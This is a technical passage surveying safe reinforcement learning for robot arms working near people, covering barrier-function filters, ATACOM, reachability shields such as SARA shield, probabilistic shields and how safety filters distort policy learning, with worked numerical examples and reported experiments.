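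Raising κ to 500 shrinks the gap to 6 mm but makes the commands jerkier. The filter uses a weighted average of the individual constraint directions, and the weights depend on κ. With margins of 0.10 and 0.11 m, the closer constraint has 62% of the weight at κ = 50 and 99.3% at κ = 500. At κ = 500, a 2 cm change in the difference between the margins is enough to shift almost all the weight to the other constraint, so the correction suddenly changes direction. Molnar and Ames note that actuators may have difficulty following the jumps that appear as κ grows without limit.

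In *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the merged function for training. Merging leaves only one constraint, so the safety layer's formula again gives the correction. Their simulated robot learned to reach a target in a plane with three fixed obstacles. The smallest margin stayed positive throughout 1,000 training episodes, and the robot was safe in all 200 test runs. They also compared their method's average solving time per training step with that of two quadratic-program solvers that can pass learning signals back to the policy.

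| Method | 3 constraints | 10 constraints | 30 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged constraint, closed form | 0.018 s | 0.024 s | 0.043 s |
| Batched quadratic program | 0.13 s | 0.25 s | 0.40 s |
| CVXPYLayer, a general convex solver | 0.84 s | 1.45 s | 2.26 s |

The closed form is 7 to 10 times as fast as the batched solver and about 50 times as fast as CVXPYLayer. These ratios compare training times, so they don't show how long a single check would take on a working robot. The time saved over a whole training run varies. For 200,000 steps with three constraints, the closed form would save about six hours compared with the batched solver. But when Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues replaced a quadratic program with a direct formula in a drone simulation, they saved about 7 minutes of a 5-hour training run, because the learning algorithm took most of the time.

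Wang and colleagues assume in their proof that the merged function is a valid CBF, but it may not be, even if each of its parts is. If one hand is to the left of the gripper and another is equally far to the right, the two constraint directions cancel. The merged constraint then no longer depends on the command, and the formula returns the policy's action unchanged. The proof also doesn't cover motor limits, which they leave to future work.

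Merging constraints can express "or" as well as "and". For example, to avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot has to be to its left, to its right, above it or below it. Molnar and Ames use a similar formula for this, but it can overstate the safety margin by ln(N)/κ, which is unsafe. Subtracting that amount makes the formula safe. In their simulation, subtracting ln(2)/κ was enough for the four sides, because only two of them meet at any corner. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) handles nested combinations of "and", "or" and "at least k of these" without smoothing. Its method uses the exact safe set and needs no more constraints than the designer started with. The paper demonstrates the method on a patrolling problem with several robots.

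### Moving along the constraint surface

All the methods so far let the policy propose any action and then correct it. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") instead changes what the policy's outputs mean, so that every output corresponds to a safe movement.

ATACOM adds a *slack variable* μ to each constraint k(s) ≤ 0, so that k(s) + μ = 0. The slack is the remaining margin, and the equation defines a surface in the combined space of states and slacks. Moving tangent to this surface keeps the equation true. ATACOM also makes the slack change more slowly as it approaches zero, so it can't reach zero in finite time. The policy chooses only how far to move in each tangent direction. One further term compensates for motion that the robot didn't command, such as an approaching hand, and another pulls the state back to the surface after small errors. The method needs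 matrix calculations but no iterative search.

Suppose the gripper moves in one dimension and is μ metres from a limit, and the slack's rate of change is proportional to 10μ. A full-strength output then moves the gripper at 10μ/√(1 + 100μ²) of its normal speed, which is 98% at 0.5 m, 71% at 0.1 m and 10% at 1 cm. A quadratic program would not change the action until a constraint became active. A drawback of the gradual slowdown is that, in this one-dimensional case, it also slows the gripper's retreat from the limit.

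Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues used ATACOM to continue training an air hockey policy on a real seven-joint KUKA arm. The policy had scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but 12% on the real table, where the puck and the arm behaved differently. After 3,000 more episodes over about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero. The 21 constraints covered joint limits and collisions with the table, and no person was involved.

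In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a TIAGo++ robot in simulation to deliver a cup while a person worked in the same space. A neural network estimated the distance from points on the robot to the person's body, whose shape is much more complex than a sphere. In 25 trials on the real robot, a participant looked at a phone and reached for an object, ignoring the robot. The robot delivered the cup without spilling in 96% of trials and never collided with the person. The smallest distance between them averaged 18.5 cm.

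Twenty-five trials without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 11% at 95% confidence, even if the trials were independent. Training in simulation produced an average of about nine collisions in 2 million steps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that safety requires perfect perception, for instance from motion capture, and a high-performance tracking controller.

They also compared ATACOM with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, giving the layer the true constraint functions so that it didn't have to learn them. The layer did much worse when another robot moved through the room. It corrects an action only once a constraint is violated, so moving obstacles require a larger margin, which limits how well the robot does its task.

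### No safe action to choose

Projection assumes that a safe action exists. Suppose the gripper is between two hands with a 5 cm margin to each, both hands close in at 0.3 m/s, and α = 2. The left hand's constraint requires the gripper to move right at 0.2 m/s or faster, and the right hand's requires it to move left at least that fast. Each constraint can be met alone, but no command meets both. Molnar and Ames show that the constraints are compatible if and only if every weighted combination that cancels the command still holds. In the example, adding the two constraints cancels the command and leaves −0.6 ≥ −0.2, which is false.

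Limited motors cause the same problem with a single constraint. If α is 10 per second, a gripper moving at 1 m/s doesn't have to slow down until the margin is 0.1 m. It would then have to brake at 10 m/s² to satisfy the barrier condition. If it can only brake at 2.5 m/s², it will still be moving at 0.71 m/s when the margin reaches zero. Reducing α to 2.5 per second removes the problem, but the gripper then starts to slow at 0.4 m, twice its stopping distance of 0.2 m.

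When constraints conflict, the result depends on the method. A quadratic-program solver reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no action, which alerts the engineer. The formula for one constraint returns an action that breaks another constraint without warning. ATACOM returns a compromise that minimises the squared error. *Reachability shields* avoid the situation by approving an action only if a complete stop can follow it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* extends the safety layer to several robots and proposes a way to handle infeasible corrections.

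Infeasibility also occurs in simulation. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a target among ten circling obstacles whose velocities were known exactly. The robot succeeded in every episode when the obstacles moved at up to half its speed, but in only 90% when they could move as fast as the robot. The researchers attribute the collisions to moments when several constraints were active and no action could satisfy them all.

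### Errors in the model and the clock

A linear constraint is accurate for the next instant but not for the next tenth of a second. If an arm 0.8 m long turns by 0.1 radians, a linear model predicts that the gripper moves in a straight line, but it follows a curve that ends 4 mm closer to the base. A person's forearm just inside that curve loses 4 mm of clearance. Halving the step to 0.05 radians reduces the error to 1 mm.

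The barrier condition has a similar weakness, because its proof assumes that the command changes continuously. If α is 20 per second, a gripper 5 cm from the limit may move towards it at 1 m/s. If the robot updates its command ten times a second, the gripper travels 10 cm before the next update and ends 5 cm past the limit. To prevent this, α times the update interval must not exceed 1. Such errors appear as brief violations that shrink when the robot updates more often. In the air-hockey simulation, 0.1% of episodes had a violation even with the correct model. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the update rate of 50 per second and to tracking errors.

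A wrong model causes errors that faster updates don't remove. If the filter underestimates the hand's approach speed by 0.2 m/s and α is 2, the margin can settle at −0.2/2 = −0.1 m, leaving 10 cm of the intended 20 cm clearance. The violation is at least bounded. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyse how well barrier functions maintain safety when the true dynamics differ from the model, and Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations under ATACOM.

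Even a bounded error can make the robot fail more often. In the test with ten obstacles moving as fast as the robot, success fell from 90% with exact velocities to 64% when the robot estimated them from noisy positions, and to 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. The direction of the error also matters. In the air-hockey simulation, overestimating the arm's speed generally caused more violations than underestimating it, because the motors couldn't carry out the commands meant to keep the arm safe.

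Unlike a closed-form solution, which takes the same time in every cycle, an iterative solver can also return a correct action too late. OptLayer takes 4 ms, which is acceptable for a robot that chooses an action every 100 ms but too long for a control cycle of 1 ms. Pham and colleagues found that their solver usually converged in about five iterations, and they always ran ten. Fixing the number makes the running time predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the tenth answer satisfies every constraint. If the solver overruns and the arm repeats its last command, a gripper moving at 1 m/s travels another 4 mm in 4 ms and 10 cm in 100 ms. The engineer therefore needs a failsafe manoeuvre ready for any cycle in which no new command arrives.

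### Deadlock in front of the person

The remaining failure is that the robot can get stuck without violating any constraint. Suppose a person's forearm lies across the table, the parts tray is directly behind it, and the policy always heads straight for the tray at 0.5 m/s. As the margin shrinks, the filter reduces the forward speed to zero. It doesn't move the gripper sideways around the arm, because it chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one, and standing still requires a correction of 0.5 m/s, while moving sideways at 0.2 m/s requires 0.54 m/s. If someone pushes the gripper 5 cm to the left, the policy's next command points slightly to the right, towards the tray, and the gripper slides back to where it was stuck.

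Control theorists call such a resting point a stable equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes the problem. The signs are a task that never finishes and a filter that corrects every action while the arm hovers 20 cm from the person. The problem won't show up in a log of safety violations.

A robot using ATACOM can also get stuck. In simulations by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a simple controller that always moved towards its target became trapped by joint limits and by the shapes of a table and a shelf. Policies that learned with ATACOM active did better on these tasks. But when the obstacle was another robot moving through the room, the simple controller did better than the learned policy, because the obstacle never blocked it for long. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that ATACOM considers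 only one step and that a robot can still end up trapped between several objects. They suggest also limiting a cumulative cost during training, so that the policy learns to avoid such places before the filter has to stop it.

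## Checking each motion against everything the person could do

A reachability shield looks further ahead than a barrier condition to make sure the robot always has a safe way to stop. It calculates everywhere the person could get to before the arm stops and everywhere the arm will pass through, and checks that the two never overlap.

### From an action to a verified motion

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed such a shield for a six-joint arm mounted on a worktable. About five times a second, the policy chooses a set of joint angles for the arm to move towards. The shield runs about 250 times a second and does the following in each cycle:

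1. It plans an intended motion towards the policy's target, within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk that are gentle on the joints.
2. It takes one time step of that motion and appends a failsafe manoeuvre, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path. Braking may use the full acceleration that the manufacturer allows.
3. It encloses each robot link and each of the person's body parts in a capsule. The capsules cover every place the link or body part could be during the motion.
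4. It tests whether any robot capsule overlaps any human capsule before the arm has stopped.
5. If there is no overlap, the arm executes the one step of the intended motion. Otherwise it executes the last failsafe manoeuvre that passed the test.

Planning a whole path 250 times a second would take too long, so the shield plans a new path only when the policy sets a new target. Otherwise, it changes only the speed along the existing path.

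Suppose the capsule around a hand has a radius of 5 cm, the camera's measurements may be 2 cm off and 30 ms late, and the hand moves at up to 1.6 m/s. After t seconds, the capsule needs a radius of 0.05 + 0.02 + 1.6 × (0.03 + t) metres. If the gripper's capsule has a radius of 8 cm, the centre lines of the two capsules must be at least 20 cm apart at the start of the motion. If the arm takes 0.2 s to stop, they must be at least 52 cm apart at the end. An arm moving at half the speed can stop in 0.1 s and needs only 36 cm, so slowing down lets the robot work closer to the person.

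### Why the check is cheap

A capsule consists of all points within a fixed distance, its radius, of a line segment. Two capsules overlap if the shortest distance between their segments is at most the sum of their radii, and a short formula with a few cases gives that distance. With 7 robot links, 15 body parts and 50 time intervals, the shield makes 7 × 15 × 50 = 5,250 overlap tests. If each test takes 100 arithmetic operations, a processor that does a billion operations a second finishes them all in about half a millisecond.

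The capsules contain all of the infinitely many paths the hand could follow during those 50 intervals, so the shield doesn't have to search through those paths. Doubling the number of body parts or the braking time only doubles the number of tests, whereas a table of all states grows exponentially with the number of joints.

The shield runs more often than the policy because frequent checks are less conservative. If the shield ran only when the policy chose a new action, each check would have to cover the full 0.2 s of that action as well as the braking time. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 32 cm in 0.2 s, so the capsule around it would have to be that much larger. At 250 checks a second, the extra movement is 0.6 cm. The policy can run more slowly because it makes longer-term decisions, such as going around the person. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*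 (2023) generalises the shield to other robots, provided they can reach a permanently safe state from any other state.

### Why the robot stays safe indefinitely

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at a standstill, which counts as safe under speed and separation monitoring (SSM). Suppose that the robot has an approved failsafe manoeuvre at the start of some cycle. If the new motion passes the check, the robot executes one step of it and can then use the failsafe manoeuvre at the end of that motion, which the same check has approved. If the new motion fails, the robot executes the old manoeuvre, which is safe whatever the person does within the assumed limits. In both cases the robot still has an approved way to stop at the start of the next cycle, so it has one in every cycle.

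If a check fails or takes too long, the robot already has a safe manoeuvre it can use, so the shield never has to find one at short notice.

The proof depends on the same assumptions about sensors, brakes and human speed as the safety condition. Thumm and Althoff assumed a maximum human speed of 2 m/s. For SARA shield, Thumm and colleagues later took a value of 1.6 m/s from the same edition of the same standard. The 2022 version also relies on the arm following its planned path exactly, whereas SARA shield allows for a bounded tracking error.

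The argument also depends on having a state that stays safe, and a stationary robot isn't always safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that has to dodge balls thrown at it. They replace braking with a backup policy trained in advance to evade obstacles. Before each action, a physics simulator runs that action followed by N steps of evasion. If the simulation shows a collision, the robot takes the backup policy's action instead.

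This check resembles the failsafe method but gives a weaker guarantee, because avoiding a collision for N steps doesn't ensure that the robot can avoid one at the next step. Kiemel and colleagues note that the check can also fail if the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can't avoid a collision, or if the obstacles don't move as simulated. For obstacles that move randomly, they train a network to estimate the probability of a collision. The network is faster than the simulation but introduces its own errors.

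### SARA shield: allowing gentle contact

Under the 2022 shield, the arm must be at a standstill before a hand can reach it, so the robot can't move while it touches the person. SARA shield keeps the same cycle but lets capsules overlap if the link's energy is below the contact threshold. Because that threshold depends on whether the arm could trap the body part, the shield has to find out whether trapping is possible. It can rule this out in any of the following cases:

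- The body part can't reach a table, a wall or another robot link that the arm could press it against.
- The gap between the link and that surface is wider than the body part.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the surface.
- The arm's design prevents the two links concerned from trapping anything between them.

The check has to cover the whole link, because the far end of a rotating link may be swinging towards the table while the closest point moves away. SARA shield does this with a closed-form bound. If one end moves away from the surface at speed v and the link rotates at ω radians per second, every point moves away at a speed of at least v − (r + L)ω, where r and L are the capsule's radius and length. For a link 0.4 m long with a radius of 0.06 m, v = 0.3 m/s and ω = 0.5 give a bound of 0.07 m/s, so the link can't trap a hand. With ω = 1 the bound is −0.16 m/s, so the shield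 has to assume that the link could trap a hand. The full formula also allows for measurement errors and for changes in speed during the interval.

The arm could also trap several body parts at once, such as two hands on top of each other. The shield treats them as a single body part with their combined thickness and the lowest of their energy thresholds.

The method limits the force of the first impact. To limit the force if the arm then keeps pressing on a trapped hand, the robot also has to detect the contact and react. In the experiments, a force sensor on the gripper triggered this reaction within 100 ms.

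### How much work the robot gets done

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the robot's workspace: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling two robot modules. Each person did each task for three minutes, which gave 30 trials. The robot stood still during the recordings. The researchers then replayed the movements in simulation while a virtual arm moved back and forth between two positions on the table. They measured efficiency as the share of its path that the arm covered, compared with an arm that had no shield.

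| Method | Efficiency | Mean computing time | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms | No |
| Dynamic SSM: stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | 0.15 ms | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 0.22 ms | No |
| Speed limit based on effective mass | 83.4% | 1.00 ms | No |
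| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms | Yes |

These efficiencies are for a blunt gripper. With sharp tools, the effective-mass method fell to 80.4% and SARA shield to 92.5%, while the others stayed the same. The two methods that rely on a speed of 0.25 m/s are not provably safe with sharp tools. The effective-mass method assumes the person stands still.

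At these rates, a job that takes an unshielded arm one minute would take 65 seconds with SARA shield, 101 seconds with dynamic SSM and almost 15 minutes with the fixed stop zone. Distinguishing free contact from trapping adds about 10 percentage points to SARA shield's efficiency. The fixed zone did badly partly because every task kept the person close to the robot, and it would lose much less time if people only walked past occasionally.

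SARA shield outperformed every other method in every trial, except for one trial against the effective-mass method. But the 30 trials came from only six people, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent trials would be. The computing times are averages, but a control cycle must be long enough for the slowest check. SARA shield's time had a standard deviation of 0.29 ms, so some checks might not fit into a 1 ms cycle. The Schunk arm in the experiments ran at about 167 cycles a second, which allowed 6 ms per cycle.

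People may behave differently next to a moving robot, so the researchers repeated the tasks with a real arm that had an edged tool. The arm achieved 93.7% with SARA shield and 55.9% with dynamic SSM, close to the simulated results. The baseline was still a simulated arm without a shield, because running a real unshielded arm next to a person would have been unsafe.

Thumm and colleagues also tested whether the arm stayed within its contact limits. To simulate trapping a body part, they drove the arm into a force-measuring device set to imitate the stiffness of the hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest and face. They used four tool shapes and measured each combination five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For sharp tools, they derived the force limit from the energy threshold E with F = √(2kE), where k is the body part's stiffness. For an edge against a hand, with k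 = 75 N/mm and E = 0.02 J, this gives 55 N.

To test free contact, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum, varied the pendulum's mass from 1.1 to 6.1 kg, and calculated the energy it received from how high it swung. That energy never exceeded the shield's threshold, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 J. The test therefore supports the claim that a free body part receives less energy than the limit, but it doesn't directly measure the robot's own energy, which can be higher. In a perfectly elastic collision, an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg passes 66% of its energy to the lightest pendulum and nearly all of it to one of similar mass. At higher speeds, the measured energy was far below the threshold, and the researchers suspect that the collisions were less elastic than they had assumed.

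### Shields computed in advance

Other shields do most of their computation before the robot starts, using a finite model that lists every state, every action and the probability of each outcome. To rule out harm completely, such a shield can remove every action that might lead to a dangerous state, as in the elimination procedure for hard constraints. This shield is safe and never interferes with a safe policy, but it blocks almost every action in a model where most actions carry a tiny risk.

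*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield that allows a small probability of harm can always be both safe and free of unnecessary interference. Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 50%, and a person is equally likely to approach from the left or the right. In either case, the robot can move slowly, which is safe, or fast, which is certain to cause harm.

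A policy that is fast on only one side, left or right, meets this limit, but one that is fast on both sides always causes harm. When the person comes from the left and the policy proposes a fast motion, the shield can't determine what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the motion may interfere with a safe policy, but allowing fast motions on both sides isn't safe.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that permit as much as they safely can. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the policy's choices and add each one that keeps the shield safe. In the example, if the shield permits fast motions on the left, it then has to block them on the right. The shield can also grow while the robot is in use, but only between episodes, because updating it at every step can let unsafe policies through.

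The tests used small simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to cross a slippery corridor without falling into a pit, with the probability of a fall limited to 10%. The shield that ruled out all risk allowed 2% of the agent's actions, while the one built from a log allowed 20% and just met the limit. An older type of shield assesses each action by how much it raises the risk, but does not guarantee that the overall risk stays within a limit. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, one version of this older shield allowed nearly every action, and the agent failed 48% of the time.

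The main drawback for a robot arm is the size of the model. The largest model in these tests had about 87,000 states, while the handover example has about 10²⁶. Computing time is less of an obstacle, because the new shields handled at least 700 queries a second even in a Python prototype. A finite model may be practical for coarse decisions, such as whether to start a handover, while a reachability shield checks the motion itself.

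The designer also has to know the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples and calculate a range for each one. The shield uses the worst values within those ranges. If an action causes no harm in 100 samples, the 95% range for its probability of harm still extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 samples without harm, it extends only to 0.04%. The ranges must be wider to have 95% confidence that all of them are correct at once.

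Their shield avoids the problem that Heck and colleagues identified because the policy must also specify, with each action, how to divide its remaining allowance of risk among the possible next states. In the example, it could assign the whole allowance to the state in which the person approaches from the left, and the shield would then refuse a fast motion on the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for a finite model with known ranges, their shield can admit every safe policy and no unsafe one.

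In simulated tasks, including versions of the game Pacman, these shields stayed within the safety limit. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often exceeded it when samples were scarce. But with few samples, the robust shields also reduced the reward, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. In a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a robot that gathers ten samples a second would need almost 12 days to collect even 1,000 samples for each combination. A person's habits may also change in that time, which would make the estimated ranges invalid.

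### A sampled check for nearly static surroundings

*X-Safe* randomly samples 1,024 sets of joint angles near the arm's current position and uses a physics simulator to find which ones cause a collision, rather than relying on a table of states or a simplified shape for the robot. It then cuts the colliding samples away with flat boundaries and repeats the process, for up to 12 rounds, until a statistical test indicates that the remaining region is almost free of collisions. Finally, it shortens the policy's action where necessary to keep the arm inside the region. Unlike projection, this keeps the action's direction in joint space.

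With the settings in the experiments, the stated guarantee is 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the region's volume is in collision. This applies to the region, not the action, so a policy that keeps choosing the dangerous 2% could collide more often. The confidence that all regions meet the 2% limit also falls as the number of regions grows. For 100 consecutive actions, the bound on the probability that at least one region fails is 100 × 0.5% = 50%. The theorem requires about 2,120 samples per round for 99.5% confidence. By the same formula, 1,024 samples give only about 92%.

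The measured collision rates were nevertheless low. In 200 simulated episodes, a Franka arm tried to pick up a can in a cluttered bin. It was in collision for 31% of time steps without a safeguard and 0.04% with *X-Safe* (the paper's text gives 0.02%). *X-Safe* lowered the success rate from 73% to 66%, while RAIL, an earlier safeguard based on reachable sets, lowered it to 53%. A real arm with an obstacle in its way hit the obstacle in every run without *X-Safe* and in none of the 25 runs with it, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54.

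The guarantee doesn't cover moving people because the simulator checks the arm against the current positions of objects. A region that is safe now may contain a person's hand a tenth of a second later. The researchers leave moving obstacles such as people to future work.

### Does worst-case prediction freeze the robot?

A robot that prepares for everything a person could do may find no safe action. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) call this the freezing robot problem in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*. A planner that had to avoid everywhere a hand could reach within one second would have to avoid most of a shared table and would rarely find a path.

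Reachability shields reduce the problem by looking ahead only until the arm can stop, which may take a fraction of a second. The robot can also resume as soon as the person moves away. But dynamic SSM still reduced the arm's efficiency by about 40% in the simulated tasks and sometimes made the real arm wait for the person to leave. SARA shield recovered most of that loss without weakening its assumption about how fast people move. It used a better model of contact, which lets the arm keep moving near a person if any collision would be gentle enough.

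Li and colleagues also allow gentle contact, but they build it into the planner, so the robot can choose a path that may touch the person. In their example, a robot pulls a sleeveless jacket onto someone's arm. The armhole is so small that the gripper has to stay within about 8 cm of the arm, so the robot has almost no room to move if its planner must rule out contact.

Their planner accepts a motion if it avoids the person or if the impact would be weak. The strength of the impact depends on the difference between the robot's velocity and the person's. A gripper moving at 0.4 m/s would touch a hand moving ahead of it in the same direction at 0.3 m/s with a relative speed of 0.1 m/s, but if the hand were moving towards the gripper, the relative speed would be 0.7 m/s. Each plan must end with the robot at a standstill, so if the planner finds no new plan, the robot follows the previous one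 to a stop, much like a robot with a failsafe manoeuvre.

In a case study with one person, the robot dressed the arm in 29 seconds when the planner allowed contact, compared with 224 seconds when it had to avoid all contact. In simulated tasks, neither version of the planner caused an unsafe collision, and the version that allowed contact needed fewer steps. However, that version took longer to calculate each step, which could cancel the benefit for a robot that has to replan 50 times a second.

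The guarantee is weaker than SARA shield's because the planner predicts the person's movement with a model learned from data. The person stays safe with a chosen probability for as long as the robot operates, but only if their movement is smooth and always follows the same rule in the same situation. A startled person might well break that assumption. Li and colleagues also replaced the wide theoretical error margins with a smaller, fixed margin in their experiments so that the robot could finish its tasks, which means the proof doesn't cover the runs they report.

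Allowing contact doesn't help a robot find a way around the person. SARA shield's failsafe manoeuvre brakes along the planned path, so if someone's forearm lies across that path, the gripper can only slow down, touch it gently or wait. To go around the forearm, the robot needs a different target, and only the policy can choose one.

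## Training under a safety filter and what it does to the learned behaviour

A policy learns to move around a person by trial and error, and a safety filter changes some of the actions it learns from. The filter protects the person during training, but the policy may end up slower or clumsier than it needs to be.

Suppose a gripper has to travel 0.6 m to a parts tray. With nobody nearby, its best speed is 0.8 m/s and the trip takes 0.75 s. When a person's hand is near the path, the highest safe speed is 0.6 m/s, but the filter can verify only 0.5 m/s, and the trained policy moves at 0.3 m/s. The trip now takes 2 s, and the extra 1.25 s has three causes:

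- Safety itself costs 0.25 s, because 0.8 m/s really is unsafe. The robot can regain this time only under a different safety condition.
- Conservatism costs 0.2 s, because the filter forbids 0.6 m/s needlessly. A more accurate check would regain it.
- Failed learning costs 0.8 s. The filter would have allowed 0.5 m/s, but the robot never gathered the data to discover that this was better, much as a search for good settings can stay trapped in one safe region. Better training can regain this time with the same filter.

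In theory, a safety filter need not make learning fail. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that training eventually reaches. *FAITH* (2026) has a related result, but it holds only for a perfect filter, which the paper's own learned filter only approximates. In practice, training runs end long before performance reaches its eventual level, and some filters remove information that the policy needs to improve.

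### Why projection hides the way back

Many learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, by estimating how the reward would change if the action changed slightly. Projection complicates this, because the robot executes the nearest safe action instead of the proposed one. For a single linear constraint g·a ≤ b, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is

I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg)

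whenever the filter makes a correction. Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this expression by g gives zero, so a small change of the proposal along g has no effect on what the robot does.

In the earlier example with g = (1, 0.5) and b = 0.5, the filter corrects both the proposal (0.8, 0.2) and the much faster proposal (1.8, 0.7) to (0.48, 0.04), so both earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

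Suppose the best action is (0.3, 0.1), well within the limit. From (0.48, 0.04), the reward rises fastest in the direction (−0.18, 0.06). The derivative of the projection turns this into (−0.06, 0.12), which runs along the boundary of the safe set. After a step of that size, the policy proposes (0.74, 0.32) and the robot executes (0.42, 0.16). From there, the best action lies exactly in the direction of −g, where the derivative is zero, so learning stops. The robot stays 0.13 m/s away from the best action, even though the filter would have let that action through unchanged.

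An engineer can treat the filter as part of the policy, and the training algorithm then calculates this derivative explicitly. If the engineer instead treats the filter as part of the environment, a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, has to learn the filter's effect from data. A perfect critic would give all aliased proposals the same value and would also provide no signal along g. Markgraf and colleagues argue that the errors real critics make can reduce the problem.

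Their simulations support this for policies that always propose the same action in the same state. Treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy in three of four tasks, and the results were similar in the fourth. Several training runs that treated the filter as part of the policy failed to converge. For one class of algorithms with random policies, the two approaches produce identical updates.

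A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. In the example, a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 0.32² + 0.16² = 0.128 points, which shrinks as the proposal approaches the safe set. A penalty that counts only the current step falls to zero at the boundary, because a safe proposal needs no correction. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic to predict future penalties. This critic can also move proposals away from the boundary.

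With one of these remedies, putting the filter inside the policy worked at least as well as penalising corrections in the environment, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. In a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles, the remedies slightly reduced the performance of random policies.

### Which action to record

If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s and the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s, the engineer has to decide which speed to store with the resulting reward. Krasowski and colleagues list four options: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or two records, one of the executed action and one of the proposed action with a penalty. Storing the executed action accurately records cause and effect, but the policy didn't choose that action, which matters for *on-policy* algorithms because they assume that their data come from the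 current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that another policy or a filter chose.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows what different algorithms need so that projection does not distort learning.

*Q-learning* estimates Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The policy then chooses the action with the highest Q. If this action is unsafe, the nearest safe action isn't necessarily the safe action with the highest Q. Suppose Q is highest at (0.8, 0.2), and falls by the square of any change in forward speed plus nine times the square of any change in sideways speed. Projecting to the nearest safe action, (0.48, 0.04), lowers Q by 0.33, whereas (0.41, 0.18) also meets the limit and lowers Q by only 0.16.

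Gros and colleagues solve this by searching for the highest Q among the safe actions. The learning rule must apply the same restriction when it estimates the value of the next state. If Q is accurate for all safe actions, this gives the optimal safe policy. But the search can be harder than a quadratic program, because a neural network's estimate of Q may have many peaks.

Algorithms that directly adjust a deterministic policy must include the derivative of the projection in the gradient calculation, because omitting it generally biases the updates. Even the correct updates are zero along g, since changing the proposed action in that direction does not change the robot's behaviour. The policy in the example would therefore still get stuck.

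A random policy needs a different update rule because projection can leave its executed actions without an ordinary probability density. If its proposals scatter symmetrically around the limit, for example, projection moves half of them exactly onto the boundary. Gros and colleagues show that the updates remain unbiased if the algorithm uses the probability of the original proposal and the advantage of the executed action. Random proposals can also land inside the safe set, which lets the algorithm find better actions there. But if the average proposal is three standard deviations beyond the limit, only about one proposal in 740 lands inside.

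Both results for direct policy updates require that the constraints active at the projected action are independent and that the projection problem has a well-behaved minimum. Under these conditions, each update points in the right direction on average, but the policy may still converge to a local optimum.

### When a shield slows learning and when it helps

In 2022, Thumm and Althoff ran an early test of shielded training with a simulated six-joint arm and a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. In each episode, they shifted the person's position by up to 20 cm in each horizontal direction and the start of the recording by up to a second. The arm lost a point for each action until it reached its goal. An episode ended when the arm reached the goal, collided with something or took 100 actions.

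The arm rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so the researchers used *hindsight experience replay*. This method treats positions the arm did reach as if they had been its goals, which turns failed attempts into useful examples. Each training run had 6,000 episodes.

In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random joint positions. By the end of training, it reached about 65% of them, with or without the shield. The unshielded arm learned slightly faster, but it had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, which would be around 1,200 collisions over the run. Running the unshielded arm's policy more often or adding a large penalty for collisions didn't improve its training.

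The shielded arm had no dangerous collisions. About 10% of its episodes ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, and about 25% ran out of time. In these unsuccessful episodes, the person had usually blocked the way to the goal. More training would not have helped in many of them, because the arm had no safe route to take.

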